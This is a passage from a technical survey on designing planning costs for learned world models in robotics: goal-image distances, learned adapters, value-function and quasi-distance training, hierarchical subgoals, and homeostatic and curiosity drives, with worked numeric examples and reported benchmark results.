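Suppose a robot has to get through a door, and only one of the scene's ten yes-or-no features, the one describing the door, matters for this task. A model that predicts the other nine features perfectly but always gets the door wrong is correct 90% of the time. A model that is always right about the door and guesses the rest at random is correct 55% of the time, but only this model will get the robot through the door.

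Lambert, Amos, Yadan and Calandra named this problem objective mismatch in 2020. In simulated control tasks, they found that how accurately a model predicted the next state did not always correlate with the reward an agent earned by planning with it. They could also alter a model so that the reward fell while the accuracy hardly changed. As a first remedy, they proposed giving some training examples more weight than others, but choosing those weights again requires some idea of what the agent will do.

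In a related result, Grimm and colleagues prove that even if a network could represent a value-equivalent model, training it to make the observed data as likely as possible may lead to a different model. With enough capacity and data, this conflict would disappear, because the model that makes the data most likely would be the true one. Objective mismatch is therefore a problem of limited models, which include all models of real-world camera images.

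Accuracy on recorded data is also a poor guide to how well a model evaluates the unusual plans that a planner tries. *WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two planners that used the same world model on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. One planner improved its actions by gradient descent, reaching a predicted final cost of 16.9 and succeeding in 42% of trials. The other, a network trained partly to imitate demonstrations, reached a predicted cost of 73.7 but succeeded in 48% of trials. The gap in success is small, and the comparison was between planners rather than models, but the much lower predicted cost did not lead to better control.

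### Serving many costs with one representation

A developer who doesn't know the agent's future costs could try to keep every feature those costs might depend on, but this requires more data. As *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains, finer abstractions have lower approximation error, but coarser ones have lower estimation error because the agent has more examples of each group of states.

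Keeping everything also slows planning. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested world models for driving and found that those with large, general-purpose image features planned accurately but took over a minute per scene, while the compact LeWorldModel was fast but planned badly. Zhu and colleagues then trained a small network to compress the large features to a sixteenth as many image patches, with a quarter as many numbers describing each patch. This made planning about a hundred times faster with little loss of quality.

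In these tests the cost was always the distance to a real camera image from a few seconds later, so the results do not show whether the compressed features would be enough for a cost that penalizes passing too close to a cyclist, for example. The planner had no safety cost. With 256 candidate trajectories, its driving score was 84.1 without the benchmark's safety terms and 67.3 with them.

Developers can make the problem easier by preparing for a limited family of cost functions. *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning* describes an agent whose environment stays the same while its reward functions are drawn from a fixed distribution. For a similar situation, Walsh and colleagues proposed solving a sample of tasks, finding the relevant features in each, and keeping every feature that was relevant at least once. They warn that a small sample may miss a feature that a rare task requires.

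Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, let an agent apply what it has learned to new costs. Suppose that every cost is a weighted sum of known features, c(s) = w·φ(s). For each policy π, the agent learns how much of each feature it will meet in future:

ψ(s) = E[φ(s₀) + γ·φ(s₁) + γ²·φ(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

The total cost of the policy is then w·ψ(s), for any weights w. In the room with the lamp, let φ record whether the door is shut and whether the lamp is on, and suppose the agent starts with the door shut and the lamp on. One policy opens the door if it is shut and otherwise waits, so its ψ is (1, 10). A second policy turns off the lamp if it is on and otherwise waits, so its ψ is (10, 1). If a new cost function assigns 1 to a shut door and 3 to a lit lamp, the agent can compute the policies' total costs, 31 and 13, without further training.

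The agent can also combine the two policies. In the method of Barreto and colleagues, it considers each possible action followed by each known policy. Here the best choice is to press the switch and then follow the door policy, for a total of 4.9. However, this works only for costs that depend on the door and the lamp. Someone has to choose the features φ beforehand, so the method doesn't determine which features the agent needs.

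Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward representations (2021) replace these hand-chosen features with learned ones. From data without rewards, the agent trains two networks, F and B, and a family of policies, each identified by a vector z. Training adjusts the networks so that

F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ≈ M(s, a, s′) / ρ(s′)

M is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit s′ if it takes action a in s and then follows policy z, and ρ is the share of s′ in the data. In every state, policy z picks the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z. When a designer later supplies a reward function r, the agent computes z as the average of r(s)·B(s) over the stored data. F(s, a, z)·z then equals the expected discounted visits to each state times the reward there, summed over all states, which is the total future reward. The policy therefore picks the action with the highest total future reward,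 without further training.

If the two networks fit M exactly, the resulting policies are optimal for every reward function. But z has a fixed number of components, usually far fewer than there are states, so the agent will misjudge some reward functions. We should expect this from Grimm and colleagues' result that only a perfect model works for every cost function. The designer also has to provide the reward for a sample of states, and the agent can learn little about states its data doesn't cover.

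In 2025, Tirinzoni and colleagues at Meta used this method to train an agent that controls a simulated human body. The agent could then follow recorded movements, take up given poses and pursue new rewards without retraining. They guided the training towards behaviour like that in unlabelled recordings of people moving, so the recordings helped determine which behaviours the agent learned well, as a person's choice of tasks would have.

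### Different features for different time spans

The features an agent needs also depend on how far ahead it plans. A driver can predict the car's path over the next few seconds. On a longer journey, other cars and traffic lights make the exact path unpredictable, but the driver can still predict the approximate route and time of arrival. LeCun's proposed hierarchical JEPA, a stack of JEPAs, therefore uses coarser representations at its upper levels, which predict further ahead.

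In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained such hierarchies with up to four levels. Each level encodes input from the level below, and each of its predictions covers twice as much time. When a four-legged robot walked through a simulated maze, a probe could recover the robot's location from every level, but it recovered the position of the legs less accurately at higher levels. The upper levels discarded little in manipulation tasks, where the fastest features changed less than twice as fast as the slowest.

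In the maze, a single-level planner succeeded in 18% of trials and a three-level planner in 73%. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues kept the single-level planner and changed only how it measured distance to the goal, using an upper-level representation. The best version reached 22% to 31%, depending on the model, so much of the gain came from dividing the route into stages. Separate representations also helped, because a three-level planner with one shared representation succeeded only a little over half as often. A fourth level lowered success to 63%.

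The hierarchy did not solve the problem of slow features. When Zhang and colleagues used real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects changed between recordings, the encoder captured the scene but not the robot. The planned arm movements were then no better than not moving. They became useful after the researchers added a loss for inverse dynamics, the method that had always captured the dot in the experiments by Sobal and colleagues.

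An upper level drops features that are hard to predict over a long period, even if a cost depends on them. The goal in the maze was a location, so the robot could ignore its legs when choosing a route. If another cost penalized joint strain, the upper level would lack the information to choose the gentler route.

### Where subgoals come from

In a hierarchical JEPA, the upper planner predicts states on the way to the goal, and the first of these becomes the target for the planner below. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested this procedure on a real robot arm, using two time scales but only one representation. Given a single goal image, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 70% of trials, and did the same with a box in 60%. The same model without the upper level never succeeded, because the arm first has to make movements that take it further from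 the goal. On Push-T, adding the upper level raised the success rate from 84% to 89% when the goal was 25 steps away, and from 17% to 61% when it was 75 steps away. The arm's remaining failures were mostly near misses and errors in judging depth, which suggests that the subgoals left out details the lower planner needed.

These systems were built without a method for deciding where one stage of a task should end and the next begin. H-JEPA uses stages of fixed length, and the researchers with the robot arm picked the intermediate points for training at random. Neither method gives a special role to natural boundaries, such as the moment when the gripper closes around the cup. Zhang and colleagues leave stages of variable length to future work.

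*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) allows stages of different lengths within one representation. Its training loss requires each subgoal to move the representation by at least a learned minimum distance, so that long stages don't shrink to trivial ones. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues instead used demonstrations already divided into complete skills, such as moving one block. With hand-written labels for the skills, their simulated robot solved over 90% of tasks requiring up to six skills. With a code learned from the scenes before and after each skill, it succeeded half to three quarters as often as with the labels on tasks of two to five skills. Much of the labels' advantage came from written rules about which actions are possible in a given state.

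A bad subgoal can do more damage than a bad action because, as Li and colleagues point out, an error at the top can misdirect all the levels below. Some methods therefore learn subgoals from recorded behaviour. *SAGE* (2026) trains a network on the current state and the final goal to predict the representation of the state reached a given number of steps later in the recording. *GEMS* (2026) combines a similar network with a memory of earlier experience. Both methods favour intermediate states that are likely to be reachable, but they depend on recordings of agents that could already make progress. A planner without such recordings has to recognize progress from its cost. This is difficult when, for example, an agent must first move around a block to push it from the other side, because the cost may still be high when it gets there.

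## Distance in latent space as a cost

The distance to a goal image is the simplest cost that works without ratings or a reward formula. Specifying a new task then takes only a new photograph.

### Searching for actions that match a goal image

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built their world model on DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on a large collection of images, and left the encoder unchanged. It divides a camera image into 14 × 14 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The predictor learned from recorded movements, most of them random, how actions change these numbers. If ŝ[T] is the predicted representation after T steps and s_g is the encoded goal image, the goal cost is

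C = ‖ŝ[T] − s_g‖²

The formula counts only the last state. To find actions with a low cost, Zhou and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which searches by repeated sampling:

1. The planner draws N action sequences at random from a bell curve.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence leads, and the cost formula scores the final state.
3. The planner keeps the K sequences with the lowest costs and calculates their mean and spread.
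4. It draws N new sequences from a bell curve with this mean and spread, and repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose a single action a moves a robot from 0 towards a goal at 2, so that the cost is (a − 2)². Among the samples −1, 0, 1 and 1.5, the lowest costs belong to 1 and 1.5. The planner centres the next round on their mean, 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.25. This moves the search closer to the goal without using the slope of the cost, but it also narrows the search quickly, so the planner can miss a good plan far from the first samples.

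With this search and regular replanning, DINO-WM reached the goal in 98% of trials in a maze, 96% in a room with a wall and a door, 92% with a two-jointed arm and 90% on Push-T, the block-pushing task. Without replanning, the cross-entropy method still solved 80% of the mazes and 86% of the Push-T trials, but gradient descent on the same cost solved only 22% and 28%. The cost seems to have many shallow dips in which gradient descent gets stuck. DINO-WM succeeded in only 34% of trials with blocks whose shapes were new to it.

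*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the method to real robot arms. Its encoder had learned from internet video. A second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, then learned to predict the effects of an arm's movements from about 62 hours of recordings in which people had steered the arm. The recordings came without any information about the task or whether the person had succeeded. The cost adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and the goal representation:

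C = ‖ŝ[T] − s_g‖₁

The researchers tested the model in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. For comparison, they tested Octo, a network that learns to copy recorded actions. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
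| Move a cup / a box already in the gripper | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
| Pick up a cup / a box and put it down elsewhere | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room, though each percentage comes from only 20 trials. The arm apparently did better at picking up and placing a cup (16 successes) than at just grasping it (13), but the difference is only three successes. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer the directions of movement from the image.

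For the pick-and-place task in *V-JEPA 2*, people gave the robot three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The robot switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. In the paper's timing comparison, the planner looked only one step ahead, so it could not have found the intermediate stages without these images. The two-level planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* did the task with one goal image and had to generate those stages itself.

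### Why a similar picture can be far away

Both costs assume that the goal is easy to reach from any state that looks like it. A wall can make this assumption false. Suppose a robot on a grid can move to a neighbouring square or wait at each step. A wall fills the column x = 0 except for a doorway at y = 4. The robot is at (−1, 0) and the goal is at (1, 0), directly behind the wall. Let the cost be the squared straight-line distance, since the image hardly changes when the robot appears two squares further to the right. The table shows the shortest route.

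| Steps taken | Position | Cost | Steps still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | (−1, 4) | 20 | 6 |
| 5 | (0, 4), in the doorway | 17 | 5 |
| 6 | (1, 4) | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | (1, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A planner that looks three steps ahead can't find any state with a cost below 4, so the robot waits beside the wall. Replanning doesn't help because the next observation is the same as the last. At a horizon of eight steps, waiting and walking through the doorway have the same total cost, and walking through becomes the better choice only at nine. With five choices at each step, the planner then has almost two million possible sequences, compared with 125 for three steps. Prediction errors also have more steps over which to build up.

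The problem gets worse if the planner adds up the cost of every predicted state, as in LeCun's formula for F. The shortest route has a total cost of 93, while waiting costs 4 per step, so the robot would have to look 24 steps ahead to choose the ten-step route over waiting. If the cost were the number of steps still needed to reach the goal, looking one step ahead would be enough.

Distance in a pretrained encoder's latent space can be a poor planning cost when the agent is far from its goal. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) used DotWall, a simulated room in which a ball has to pass through a doorway to reach the other side. They placed the ball at every permitted position and measured the latent distance between its image and the goal image. With both encoders, I-JEPA and DINOv2, this distance was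 often a good guide to the goal when the ball was near it and a poor one when the ball was further away. When the wall blocked the straight line to the goal, a planner using I-JEPA distances succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials.

A goal cost can also fail when there is no obstacle. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) examined scenes in which most of the image stays the same whatever the agent does. The cost was almost flat in these scenes, so the planner had no direction to follow and succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss, which also trains the network to infer the actions, raised the success rate to about 35%. Using a stronger pretrained encoder instead did not produce the same improvement. Shuffling the actions among the training examples brought success back down to 0.2%, which shows that the improvement came from the information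 in the actions.

### Learning progress from the agent's own trips

Mylonas and Spyropoulos left their encoder and world model unchanged and altered only the calculation of the cost. They put a small network, called an adapter, between the representation and the distance formula. The encoder, I-JEPA, describes an image with 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each, and the adapter A transforms every patch separately:

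C_A(s, s_g) = average over patches i and components j of (A(s_i)_j − A(s_g,i)_j)²

At first the adapter returns its input unchanged, so the planner behaves as before. The training signal comes from the order of events. If a trip ended at the goal, a state that the agent visited later was probably nearer the goal than one it had visited earlier. For an earlier state e and a later state l, the loss is

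L = max{0, m + C_A(l, s_g) − C_A(e, s_g)}

where m is a margin. In the grid example, the cost rises from 5 to 8 as the robot takes its second step towards the doorway. With a margin of 1, the loss for this pair is 4, and it disappears only when the later state costs at least 1 less than the earlier one.

This method needs successful trips, but with the original cost the agent can reach the goal only from nearby. It starts close by and practises from wider and wider areas, using the latest adapter each time. In DotWall, it went through eight areas around 12 goals, and 5,721 of its 6,121 trips succeeded. Before making comparisons, the program removes loops in which the agent returned to an earlier position. It also uses failed trips, ranking their states by how close they came to successful routes.

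Mylonas and Spyropoulos then tested the original and adapted costs on the same 50 cases in each environment, with goals held out of the adapter's training. The adapted cost raised the success rate from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in PointMaze, a U-shaped maze. Nearly all of the gain came from cases that needed a detour. When the goal was in the other room of DotWall, successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. In PointMaze, every case that needed no detour succeeded with either cost.

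The researchers also moved the wall and the doorway without retraining the adapter. For pairs of positions in the room opposite the goal, the original distance correctly ranked which had the shorter route in 48.5% of comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. The adapted distance was correct in 77.1%. This suggests that the adapter had learned something about doorways in general, although the researchers tested only this ranking and did not run the planner in the new rooms.

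No one rated the individual states, but the training program had to know whether each trip had succeeded and be able to place the ball at chosen starting points. For a real robot, somebody has to provide a way to do both. The number of starting points could also grow very fast with the number of coordinates. If ten values per coordinate are enough, a ball on a plane needs 100 starting points, whereas an object with three coordinates for position and three for orientation needs a million. Developers can also learn distances from the order of frames in videos of people instead of from practice trips.

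### Making the relevant differences count

An encoder can record exactly what a task needs even if distance in its latent space is a poor cost. Suppose one component of the representation describes a shadow and has a variance of 1, while another describes the angle of a block and has a variance of 0.01. A probe can recover the angle perfectly by multiplying the second component by ten. But a component with variance λ contributes 2λ on average to the squared distance between two random states, so the shadow contributes 2 and the angle 0.02. The block's angle therefore has almost no effect on the plan.

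Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, call this contribution metric leverage. They found the same mismatch in LeWorldModel, the world model that relies on SIGReg to prevent collapse. Probes could recover most of the task state, such as an object's position and orientation, but distances in latent space were only weakly related to distances between task states. Their remedy, SCALE, adds a third term to the training loss:

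L_corr = 1 − corr(‖s_i − s_j‖², ‖q_i − q_j‖²)

Here q is the list of state variables that matter for the task, and corr is the correlation over sampled pairs of images i and j. In half of the pairs, both images come from the same short recording, and in the other half they come from different recordings. The training program gets q from the simulator, but the finished planner uses only images and takes no longer than before.

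The table shows how well the distances agreed before the change, measured by rank correlation, and how often planners reached the goal. The success rates are averages over five levels of computing effort for an improved version of the cross-entropy method.

| Task | Agreement: LeWorldModel | Agreement: DINO-WM | Success: LeWorldModel | Success: with SCALE | Success: DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
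| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9% | 68.3% | 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8% | 81.4% | 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3% | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9% | 83.4% | 90.4% |

SCALE improved the average on every task. It also did so with the ordinary cross-entropy method, although the gain on Reacher was then only 0.3 percentage points. To check whether state information alone explained the gains, Hu and colleagues trained a comparison model to predict q from the representation. This model encoded the state very well but usually gained less than SCALE, though it did slightly better on Push-T.

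The table also shows that agreement between distances only partly explains success. On Push-T, Reacher and Cube, DINO-WM's distances matched the task state far better than LeWorldModel's, yet it succeeded less often. On Push-T and Reacher, its predictions were also much less accurate relative to the spread of its representations, and a good distance helps little when the model mispredicts where an action leads.

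Hu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse the planner's choice can be than the best plan it considered. If predictions are perfect, the limit is 2σ√(M(1 − ρ)), where M is the number of plans, ρ is the correlation between latent and true distance to the goal, and σ is the standard deviation of the plans' true squared distances from the goal. With 100 plans and a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 6.3 standard deviations, which is too loose to rule out much. Correlation measures agreement across all the plans, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest cost, and that may be the plan whose cost is least accurate.

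SCALE also depends on what q contains. If q is the robot's coordinates, two positions on either side of a wall are still close in q, and SCALE does nothing to separate them. SCALE makes the cost reflect the chosen variables more faithfully, whereas the adapter changes which positions count as close.

### Straightening the path to the goal

A path that bends back on itself can end near its starting point after many steps. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, therefore train the encoder to make paths straighter in latent space. They compare the directions of two successive changes in the representation:

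v[t] = s[t+1] − s[t]

L_curv = 1 − (v[t]·v[t+1]) / (‖v[t]‖ ‖v[t+1]‖)

The penalty is 0 if the path continues in the same direction, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it reverses. Along a straight path with steps of equal length, the distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them. The method needs only recorded movements, which can be random, and uses no rewards or success signal.

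Straighter paths should also help gradient descent. Wang and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which the next state is A·s + B·a, with fixed matrices A and B. Gradient descent is slow when the cost is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, and the condition number measures this imbalance. If A differs from the identity matrix by at most ε, the condition number for a plan of K steps is at most

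κ(B)² · ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2(K − 1))

For five steps, the second factor is about 5 when ε is 0.1 and 6,561 when ε is 0.5. The proof doesn't cover the nonlinear predictors the researchers used, or the abrupt changes when a robot touches an object.

Wang and colleagues added a small trainable network to DINOv2 and planned by gradient descent without replanning. The curvature penalty raised success from 44% to 94% in a U-shaped maze, from 80% to 91% in a room with a wall, and from 70% to 77% on Push-T. In another maze, touching the right wall transported the agent to the left side, and they show a successful plan that used this shortcut. The two sides look far apart in the image, so the latent distances had to reflect more than appearance.

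The benefit was less reliable over longer distances. With goals 50 steps away and replanning allowed, the same penalty raised success from 72% to 88% in a larger maze, but on Push-T success was 27% without it and 24% with it. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) tested the penalty in LeWorldModel, whose paths on Push-T are already fairly straight after ordinary training. It reports clearer gains on a cube task and a two-room task than on Push-T.

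### Distance as a value function

The ideal goal cost is the total cost of getting to the goal. If every step away from the goal costs 1, this total is the number of steps still needed, and its negative is the value function. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train the encoder so that distances approximate this total directly. For a state s and a goal g, they define

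d(s, g) = ‖Enc(s) − Enc(g)‖

and compare each distance with the one after the next recorded step:

δ = d(s[t], g) − (1 + γ·d(s[t+1], g))

The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. A positive δ means that the recording contains a shorter route to the goal than the current distance implies. The loss is τδ² when δ is positive and (1 − τ)δ² when it is negative, with τ close to 1. For τ = 0.9, a positive δ counts nine times as much as a negative δ of the same size. The distances can therefore approach those of the best routes in the data, even if the agent moved at random during the recordings. The goals are states from the same data, so training needs no success signal.

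Destrade and colleagues compared this with an ordinary JEPA on 200 cases with a wall and 80 in mazes whose layouts the model had not seen in training. They ran the wall cases with small and large movements. They also tried a quasi-distance, which may be different from A to B than from B to A.

| How the encoder learned | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with VICReg's penalties against collapse | 55% | 89% | 54% |
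| Distance as a value function | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Quasi-distance as a value function | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Quasi-distance and prediction together | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The ordinary distance helped with the wall but not in the maze, where only the quasi-distance did better than prediction. Training the encoder for both aims at once also gave worse results than training it for the value function alone and fitting the predictor afterwards. The best representation for predicting the next state seems to differ from the best one for measuring distance to a goal. The adapter avoids this conflict because the world model keeps the original representation and only the cost uses the new one. Wang and colleagues similarly added a second distance, measured in a summary of the whole image, to the planning cost. This raised the success rate on Push-T with distant goals by up to nine percentage points.

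Distant goals remain difficult for a learned value function. Pairs of distant states are rare in the training data compared with the number of possible pairs, and discounting makes their distances hard to tell apart. With γ = 0.98, the 11th step adds 0.82 to the total cost, but the 101st adds only 0.13. A small error in the network can hide the difference between a step toward the goal and a step away from it. Destrade and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of representations for this reason.

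They also warn that their loss is biased when outcomes depend on chance. If a robot throws a ball at a basket and scores once in ten attempts, a high τ gives most weight to the successful throw. The distance then becomes too short, as if the robot could score whenever it chose.

### Why the way back can cost more

The Euclidean distance between two points is the same in both directions, but the number of steps needed to travel between them often isn't. Suppose a robot can roll off a ledge in one step but needs nine steps to get back up by a ramp. A symmetric distance must give one number for both trips. Even the best compromise, 5, overestimates the trip down by four steps and underestimates the trip up by four, so a planner using it will choose the descent too rarely and the climb too often.

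A quasi-distance keeps two properties of an ordinary distance. Every state is at distance zero from itself, and going from a to c never costs more than going from a to b and then from b to c. Travel costs satisfy this condition because passing through b is one of the ways to reach c. A quasi-distance doesn't have to be symmetric. If h is 1 on the ledge and 0 below it, for example, the following formula gives the right number of steps in both directions:

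d(a, b) = 9·max(0, h(b) − h(a)) + max(0, h(a) − h(b))

Destrade and colleagues used a more general formula with learned components, which Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola had introduced in 2022. The quasi-distance did better even where the cost was the same in both directions, which Destrade and colleagues attribute to its greater flexibility. Their results therefore do not show that asymmetry was the problem.

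An example shows why flexibility may matter. Four rooms form a ring, and each has a door to the next, so neighbouring rooms are one step apart and opposite rooms are two steps apart. If Euclidean distances matched these step counts, the second and fourth rooms would both lie exactly halfway between the first and third. They would then be at the same point, although they should be two steps apart. No encoder can therefore make Euclidean distances match the step counts in this ring. Straightening cannot help, because a path that returns to its starting point has to bend.

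Some changes can't be undone, such as a robot breaking a vase, but a discounted cost stays finite even when the goal is unreachable. With a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.98, never reaching the goal costs 50, while reaching it after 200 steps costs 49.1. A learned value function can easily confuse the two, and the planner would then treat restoring the vase as slow rather than impossible.

### How far results from small tasks carry

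Success rates in these studies need to be compared with the rate for doing nothing. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) tested DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC on 90 simulated tasks with a robot hand and objects. An arm that never moved met the criterion for success in 69 of them (77%). Without any training for these tasks, the planner succeeded in 75 (83%) with DINO-WM and 80 with V-JEPA 2-AC. The known solutions worked in all 90. After the researchers trained the predictors further on recordings that resembled the planner's inputs, the two models reached 82 and 84. Better prediction thus brought a clear gain without any change to the distance formula.

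The adapter's results in DotWall are more convincing on this point, because a ball that starts in the other room can't succeed by staying where it is. But Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested a ball with only two coordinates, and all four repairs were tested only in simulation. The repairs also used different world models and planners, so their gains can't be compared. A cost trained to guide a ball through a doorway may or may not work when a robot has to open a drawer before putting a spoon in it. In that task, a planner needs to recognize progress from how the objects are arranged, and no map of the shortest routes exists.

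It is unclear which encoder is the best starting point. According to Wang and colleagues, Terver and colleagues found in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2026) that DINOv2 gave the best planning results in two-dimensional navigation, ahead of its successor DINOv3 and of V-JEPA 2. *LeWAM* (2026), however, reports an average success rate of 91.5% on four tasks, including Push-T, for an encoder trained together with the world model, against 82.7% for unchanged DINOv2 features. That comparison used one summary vector per image, and Zhou and colleagues had already found that such a vector loses much of the information in the image patches. In their Push-T test, success was 44% with the summary vector and 90% with the patches. Hu and colleagues' table suggests that the best choice depends mainly on the task, since DINO-WM is ahead in navigation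 and LeWorldModel in the other three tasks.

### Aims that no goal image can express

Even with a perfect travel distance, the agent could only work out how to reach the state in the picture, and the picture specifies far too much for many tasks. If a photograph of a tidy table also shows a chair by the window, and someone has since moved the chair, the robot can lower its cost by moving it back. The distance formula doesn't distinguish the chair's accidental position from the intended goal. When several results are acceptable, a person can supply a picture of each and use the distance to the nearest one as the cost. That works for a cup that may stand on either of two shelves, but "put it anywhere out of the child's reach" would require a very large number of pictures.

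Other aims don't show in the final image. An opaque mug looks the same whether it is full or empty, so a robot can turn it upside down on the way and still achieve a cost of zero. A terminal cost also doesn't measure how fast the robot moved, how close it came to someone's hand or how likely an accident was. LeCun's guardrail objectives are meant to cover such conditions, which a picture of the result can't express. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that language would often be a more natural way to state a goal, and leaves the connection with language models to future work.

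A picture is also a poor way to specify a goal that has no end point, such as keeping a battery charged or a room below 25 degrees. The cost has to depend on the charge or the temperature rather than on resemblance to one moment. A picture also doesn't work when the goal is to answer a question. If the robot is supposed to find out whether the back door is locked, the person asking doesn't know which picture to provide, and a robot given a picture of a locked door might lock the door to match it.

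## Built-in drives: energy, damage, curiosity and influence

A cost computed from the battery sensor can express "keep the battery charged" without a picture. In LeCun's design, such terms belong to the intrinsic cost. He suggests raising it when energy runs low, when a force overloads the robot, or when heat, electricity or chemicals could damage it. He suggests lowering it when the agent stands up, meets a new situation or has an observable effect on the world. He doesn't give formulas for these drives. Other researchers have proposed several, each with a known failure mode.

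### Energy as distance from a set point

Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and other internal variables within narrow limits, which physiologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into an objective for a learning agent. If hᵢ is the current level of an internal variable and hᵢ* is its ideal level, or set point, the drive is

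D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

and an outcome that changes the internal state from H to H + K earns the reward

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = m = 2, the drive is the ordinary distance to the set point. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which reproduces several facts about animals. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, one unit of energy earns a reward of 9 if the robot is 5 units short, but only 3 if it is 2 units short. If the robot that is 2 units short is also 5 units too hot, that unit earns only 0.3, so the robot will cool down first. The robot also avoids risk. From a deficit of 3, a certain gain of one unit leaves a drive of 4, whereas an even chance of gaining two units or nothing leaves an average drive of 5.

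LeCun's agent would use the drive itself as a cost, rather than the reduction in the drive as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin prove that both lead to the same behaviour if the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor γ below 1,

Σ γᵗ·(D[t] − D[t+1]) = D[0] − (1 − γ)·Σ γᵗ·D[t+1]

so the plan with the largest total reward also has the smallest total deviation. Without discounting, the rewards over T steps add up to D[0] − D[T], whatever happened in between. A robot that almost ran out of power and recovered would score as well as one that stayed near its set point. LeCun's formula for F avoids this problem because it adds up the drive at every step.

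A homeostatic agent can also act before a need arises. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, the agent learned to warm itself when a cue signalled a coming dose of alcohol, which would lower its body temperature. According to a review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have since extended the method to camera images, continuous movements and a real robot. Simulated agents learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds vulnerability, meaning that a deficit makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. For example, a robot with a nearly empty battery may be too weak to climb the ramp to its charger.

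The symmetric formula has an odd consequence. If the set point is a charge of 80% and the battery is at 95%, the robot can lower its cost by wasting energy. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) therefore also considers a one-sided version, which penalizes only the deficit:

C = Σᵢ αᵢ·max(0, hᵢ* − hᵢ)

A more serious failure occurs when the agent misjudges how an outcome will affect it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharine, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. To model overeating, they add a constant T to the reward for very tasty food. Suppose the drive is the squared distance from the set point, each bite moves the agent one unit, and T = 4. At the set point, the next bite gives a reward of −1 + 4 = 3, and the one after gives −3 + 4 = 1. The agent stops only two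 units past the set point. A robot with an extra reward for docking could stay at its charger too long for the same reason.

### Damage

The natural cost for damage is one-sided, such as max(0, force − limit)² for each joint. Learning which actions lead to damage is difficult because a robot's first mistake may destroy it.

Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point and knew nothing about the effects of their actions. Over 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61. An agent that moves at random usually steps back before it gets far, and by then it has learned that the outward step was punished. This protection depends on the steps being small. A robot at the top of a staircase can go from intact to broken in one step, so it has to rely on its world model, which may have been trained without any examples of a fall.

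An agent with only the energy and damage drives can keep its cost low by standing still at the charger. It would collect very little data for its world model. LeCun includes curiosity and observable impact partly to give the world model more varied situations to learn from.

### Curiosity as prediction error

The simplest formula for curiosity rewards the agent when its predictions are wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used

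r = ‖f(x[t], a[t]) − φ(x[t+1])‖²

where φ turns an image into features and f predicts the next features. They trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game scores only to evaluate them. With features from inverse dynamics, the curious agent scored higher than a random one in 75% of the Atari games. With features from an untrained random network, it did so in 70%.

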